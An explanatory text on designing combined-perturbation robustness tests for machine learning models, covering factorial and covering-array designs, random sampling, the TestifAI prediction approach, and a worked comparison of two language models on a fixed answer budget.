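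With five factors, 16 configurations are enough to separate all the single and pair effects from one another. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses such a design to study five optional changes to small language models, with two training runs per configuration. Five configurations have one change, ten have three, and one has all five. The analysis needs all 16 configurations to estimate 16 numbers (an average, five single effects and ten pair effects), so none are left to check its assumption that interactions among three or more changes are small.

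This half of the combinations doesn't include the clean configuration, which a tester needs to establish that two models are near-equal. The other half includes it, along with all ten pairs and five sets of four, but has no single changes. The tester can instead run the clean configuration, the five single changes and the ten pairs, which also takes 16 runs. The interaction scores have about twice the standard error, but the tester can calculate each one from four scores without assuming anything about larger combinations. This is usually the better choice for comparing two models.

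### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of configurations in which every combination of settings for any two factors occurs at least once. Stronger versions cover every combination for any three or more factors. For three on/off factors, a covering array can have four configurations, one for each possible setting of the first two factors, with the third factor on whenever exactly one of the first two is on.

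| Run | Typos | Extra spaces | Shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain off–off, off–on, on–off and on–on. At least four runs are needed, because two factors alone have four combinations. The runs are the clean configuration and the three runs with two factors on, as in the blur example, so they have the same aliases. A tester can therefore use a covering array that includes every pair of settings and still not be able to tell what caused a drop.

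Its advantage is how slowly it grows. For *k* on/off factors, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the minimum number of runs as the smallest *N* for which

*k* ≤ C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Six runs cover all pairs of ten factors. Seven cover all pairs of 15, the number of perturbations in Brittlebench, which has 32,768 combinations in all.

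But those seven runs would make a poor robustness test. In the standard construction, one run applies all 15 perturbations and each of the other six applies five. Few questions would still be answerable with that many perturbations at once, so two models with similar accuracy might both end up guessing.

Factors with more levels need more runs. If contrast, scale and blur have six levels each, 36 runs can cover every pair of levels from any two factors, compared with 216 runs for the full set. A tester can number the levels of each factor from 0 (unchanged) to 5, run all 36 combinations of contrast and scale, and set the blur level in each run by adding the contrast and scale levels and taking the remainder after dividing by six. One of these runs is clean, 15 change two factors and 20 change all three.

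Some settings can't occur together. In Parupudi's fragility grid, likelihood scoring hides the answer options, so it can't be combined with a new option order. Serra and colleagues point out that such forbidden pairs make an easy design problem hard to solve exactly, and that testers often just patch a standard array by hand. With only a few factors, a tester can use a program to check that the patched array still covers every permitted pair.

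### How many factors does it take to cause a failure?

Covering arrays became popular in software testing because most failures seem to depend on only a few conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this the interaction rule. According to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, progressively fewer failures involve three or more, and all or nearly all involve at most six.

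Much of the evidence comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 medical device recalls with usable records, testing all pairs of settings would have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective in software that planned a spacecraft's operations, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface.

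The rule doesn't carry over directly to learned models. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that many software faults are deterministic, so a test needs to include the harmful combination only once. A learned model's behaviour, however, depends on how often combinations appeared in its training data. A robustness test also measures a change in accuracy rather than a pass or fail. A combination of typos and shuffled options might lower accuracy from 80% to 71%, and measuring that drop takes hundreds of items. Running the combination on a single item shows almost nothing about which of two models handles it better.

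A weaker version has some support. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, tested three kinds of classifier on datasets about incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer, and found that a subset of the input features was enough to determine most predictions. But these features were columns in a table rather than perturbations, and the classifiers were much simpler than a language model.

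Evidence from perturbations suggests that a suite limited to pairs would leave out some of the most damaging realistic inputs. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran all 1,296 combinations of four perturbations at six levels on each of four tasks, then picked out the configurations that did the most damage for a given closeness to the original input. Of the 27 they found for an image classifier, six involved three or four perturbations under one measure of closeness, and 16 did under another. This doesn't show that three-way interactions are common, because the separate effects of several perturbations can add up to a large drop in performance.

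### Random sampling of configurations

A tester can also draw configurations at random, giving more weight to those that are common in use. This is the simplest way to estimate average accuracy when there are many factors. If each of 1,000 items gets its own randomly drawn configuration, average accuracy has the same standard error as in an ordinary 1,000-item test, whether there are five factors or 50. Both models should receive each item in the same configuration, so that the comparison remains paired.

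A small random sample of configurations can miss some combinations of settings. Fifteen on/off factors form 105 pairs with four settings each, or 420 combinations. Seven random configurations, with each factor on half the time, would miss about 56 of them on average, whereas a covering array of the same size misses none. With 30 random configurations, the chance of missing any is below 8%.

Switching on half of 15 factors would usually ruin the input, so the tester should make each change rarer. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) treats the probability of each change as part of the design, which can then resemble either a full or a fractional factorial. If each factor is switched on with probability 2/15, an item has two changes on average. A given pair then occurs in about 18 of 1,000 items, enough to contribute to an average but far too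 few to compare two models on that pair.

Two methods for language models help testers decide how much to sample. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) samples rewordings that preserve a prompt's meaning and estimates how many are needed for a reliable result. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) uses patterns shared across prompts and questions to estimate results that the tester hasn't run. On MMLU, it accurately estimated how performance was spread over 100 prompt templates, using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. That spread shows how often a model does badly, but not which combination of changes is responsible.

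### Predicting the combinations that nobody ran

TestifAI, the framework by Arif and colleagues, runs the simpler combinations and predicts the rest. With three perturbations at six levels, it works as follows:

1. It runs the clean configuration, the 15 single changes and the 75 pairs.
2. It feeds each configuration images in batches of 100 and stops early if accuracy settles, which it judges by whether the last few batch results differ by less than 0.005.
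3. It records the severity levels and whether the model was right for every image tested, and trains a random forest on these records. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts configurations by questions such as "is blur above level 2?"
4. The forest predicts accuracy for the 125 configurations with three perturbations. Users can then ask for the average over a region, such as all configurations with blur above level 2.

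With four perturbations, 171 of the 1,296 configurations are clean or apply only one or two perturbations. The forest predicts the results for those that apply three or four.

Arif and colleagues also describe a test of whether a forest is needed at all. If perturbations act independently, the product of the single-factor accuracies should predict the accuracy of a pair. The test compares each observed accuracy *r*′, measured on *N* items, with its predicted value *r*:

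χ² = sum of (*r*′ − *r*)² ÷ [*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *N*]

If the predictions are right, each configuration should add about 1 to the total, so a total far above the number of configurations is evidence against independence.

The product of the single-perturbation accuracies should be divided by clean accuracy, because it otherwise counts errors on clean items twice. For a model that scores 90% when clean and 80% under each of two independent perturbations, the uncorrected prediction is about 7 points too low. With 1,000 items, this configuration alone would add about 22 to the test's total, and the test would report an interaction where there is none. For three perturbations, the tester should divide by clean accuracy twice. Without that correction, the prediction is only slightly too low for a classifier with a clean accuracy of 98.4%, but about a third too low for one at 82.2%.

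Independence in pairs also doesn't guarantee independence in larger combinations. For example, a classifier with three usable cues might cope with losing any two and fail only when it loses all three. Arif and colleagues still think pairwise independence is likely to extend to larger combinations in realistic cases.

They evaluated TestifAI on five tasks. The savings in the table are reductions in the number of model runs on single inputs, compared with testing all 216 combinations of three perturbations.

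| Task | Clean accuracy | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 72.7% |
| Common objects | 94.7% | 61.6% |
| Objects in driving scenes | 82.2% | 73.2% |
| Traffic signs | 97.6% | 83% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 91.2% | 58% |

The paper summarizes this as a saving of 60–80%, with an aggregate error below 7%. Skipping combinations of three changes accounts for 58 percentage points of the saving in every task, and early stopping accounts for the rest. Training on single changes and pairs also gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen configurations.

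Errors were larger in the hardest region, where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above. The training data included none of the region's 27 configurations, and the error in their predicted average accuracy reached 10.9 percentage points on one task. Larger errors can be expected there because a forest predicts by averaging results from its training data. It can't predict an accuracy below the lowest of those results, even if a third perturbation pushes the real accuracy lower.

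For single configurations, more than 90% of the forest's errors were within 10 points, but that figure includes the 91 of the 216 configurations that it was trained on. If nearly all of the large errors were among the other 125, up to one in six of the predictions for those configurations could have been off by more than 10 points. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings using some actual results for three perturbations at once, which a user who had run only single changes and pairs wouldn't have.

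### What predictions can do for near-equal models

Predictions with errors of this size are too inaccurate to rank two models that are one or two points apart. If each model's predicted accuracy is typically off by 5 points and the errors are unrelated, the predicted gap is typically off by about 7 points. The errors might partly cancel if the forest's predictions are wrong in the same way for both models, but the TestifAI experiments used one model per task, so they couldn't test this.

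Early stopping can also leave the accuracy estimate imprecise. After 400 images, an accuracy of 80% still has a standard error of 2 points, however steady the last few batches looked. The two models may stop at different points and so be tested on different items. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models in software engineering, recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a precision chosen in advance or the budget runs out. To compare two models, the tester should apply that rule to the gap between them and stop both at the same item.

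Predictions are still useful for choosing which combinations to run. If a forest trained on each model's results predicts a gap of 12 points for one combination and almost none for the others, that combination is worth measuring. The search program in TESTNAV can also find candidates. It starts from random configurations and repeatedly makes new ones from those that do the most damage while staying close to the original inputs. It found the target configurations sooner than random search in all eight comparisons, but a simpler search was faster still in five.

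Searching for combinations that exploit one model's weaknesses would bias the comparison against that model. The tester should either search for combinations that are hard for both models on average, or search each model separately and test both models on all the combinations found. Either way, the final measurement should use new items.

### What makes a joint suite fair?

The order of perturbations can change the resulting input. For example, blurring a photograph smooths out some of the noise if the noise was added first. In text, a program that replaces words with synonyms may not recognize a word that already contains a typo. The natural choice is the order in which the changes happen in use. For a photograph, that means fog, then motion blur, then noise from the camera's sensor, and finally file compression. If there is no natural order, the tester can draw one at random for each item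 and use it for both models.

Factors should be severe enough that scores don't all stay near 100%, but mild enough that neither model is reduced to guessing, since the test can't separate the models in either case. If a model starts at 80%, two factors that each lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points would leave joint accuracy at around 60% to 70%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Severities can be chosen using the two models' average accuracy in a short pilot on separate items, so that the choice favours neither model. A factor that causes no drop by itself can stay in the suite, since it may still lower accuracy in combination with others.

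The combinations tested should also occur in use. A company could count how often typos, unusual spacing and second-language phrasing appear together in its users' messages, then weight the configurations by those counts. Automatic measures of input quality help exclude ruined inputs. But Arif and colleagues show pairs of images with the same realism score where the object is identifiable in only one, so people still need to check a sample of the combined inputs.

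Finally, the tester should fix the design before seeing any results. Krishnamachari recommends listing the test conditions in advance, reporting all of them, and choosing one primary measure that can't change afterwards. The tester should also save the perturbed inputs, so that both models receive the same typos. Krishnamachari also advises running trials in a shuffled order. If one model runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change to the hardware or software in between could look like a difference in robustness.

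### A worked procedure on a fixed budget

Suppose a tester can collect 16,000 answers from each of two language models, X and Y, and treats models within one point of each other as near-equal. With five on/off factors, a full factorial would use all 16,000 answers to test 500 questions in each of 32 configurations. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, the gap in each configuration would have a standard error of 2 points, which is too large to settle a close comparison. The tester instead sets aside 500 questions for exploration and 4,000 for a final test.

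The exploration starts with the clean configuration and the five single changes, which takes 3,000 answers per model.

| Configuration | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Typos | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Extra spaces | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| Shuffled options | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| Options labelled with digits | 78.0% | 77.4% |
| Added quotation marks | 79.0% | 79.4% |

No single change separates the models. The tester records every answer and uses these records to forecast each model's score for each pair of changes. For example, the share of questions that X gets right both with typos alone and with shuffled options alone is 72.2%, and for Y it is 71.6%. Those will be the joint scores if combining the changes causes no new failures and corrects no answer that was wrong under at least one of the changes alone.

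Next, the tester runs all ten pairs on the same 500 questions, which takes 5,000 answers per model. With typos and shuffled options together, X scores 71.6% and Y scores 66.0%. X is close to its forecast, but Y loses a net 28 questions that it got right under each change alone. X is right and Y wrong on 64 questions, and Y is right and X wrong on 36, which gives a *p* value of about 0.005.

That isn't yet a good reason to choose X. With ten pairs, the corrected threshold is also 0.005, so the result is borderline. Even if the models were equally robust, the largest of ten independent gaps with a standard error of 2 points would average nearly 4 points. The tester had therefore decided beforehand to follow up the largest gap only if it exceeded 4 points and the combination was common in use, and this gap meets both conditions.

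Each model uses its remaining 8,000 answers on the 4,000 fresh questions, answering each once clean and once with both typos and shuffled options. On the clean versions, Y leads by 0.2 points, so the models are still near-equal. On the combined versions, only X is right on 460 questions and only Y on 340, which gives X a lead of 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.4. This lead is smaller than the 5.6 points seen during exploration, as expected after picking the largest of ten gaps, but the whole interval lies above the one-point margin. Because this single comparison was planned in advance, it needs no correction for the ten pairs.

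If no pair had qualified, the tester could have given each of the 4,000 fresh questions two configurations drawn at random in proportion to how often they occur in use. The tester could then have used the same 8,000 answers to estimate which model is more accurate on average across all combinations, including those of three or more changes.
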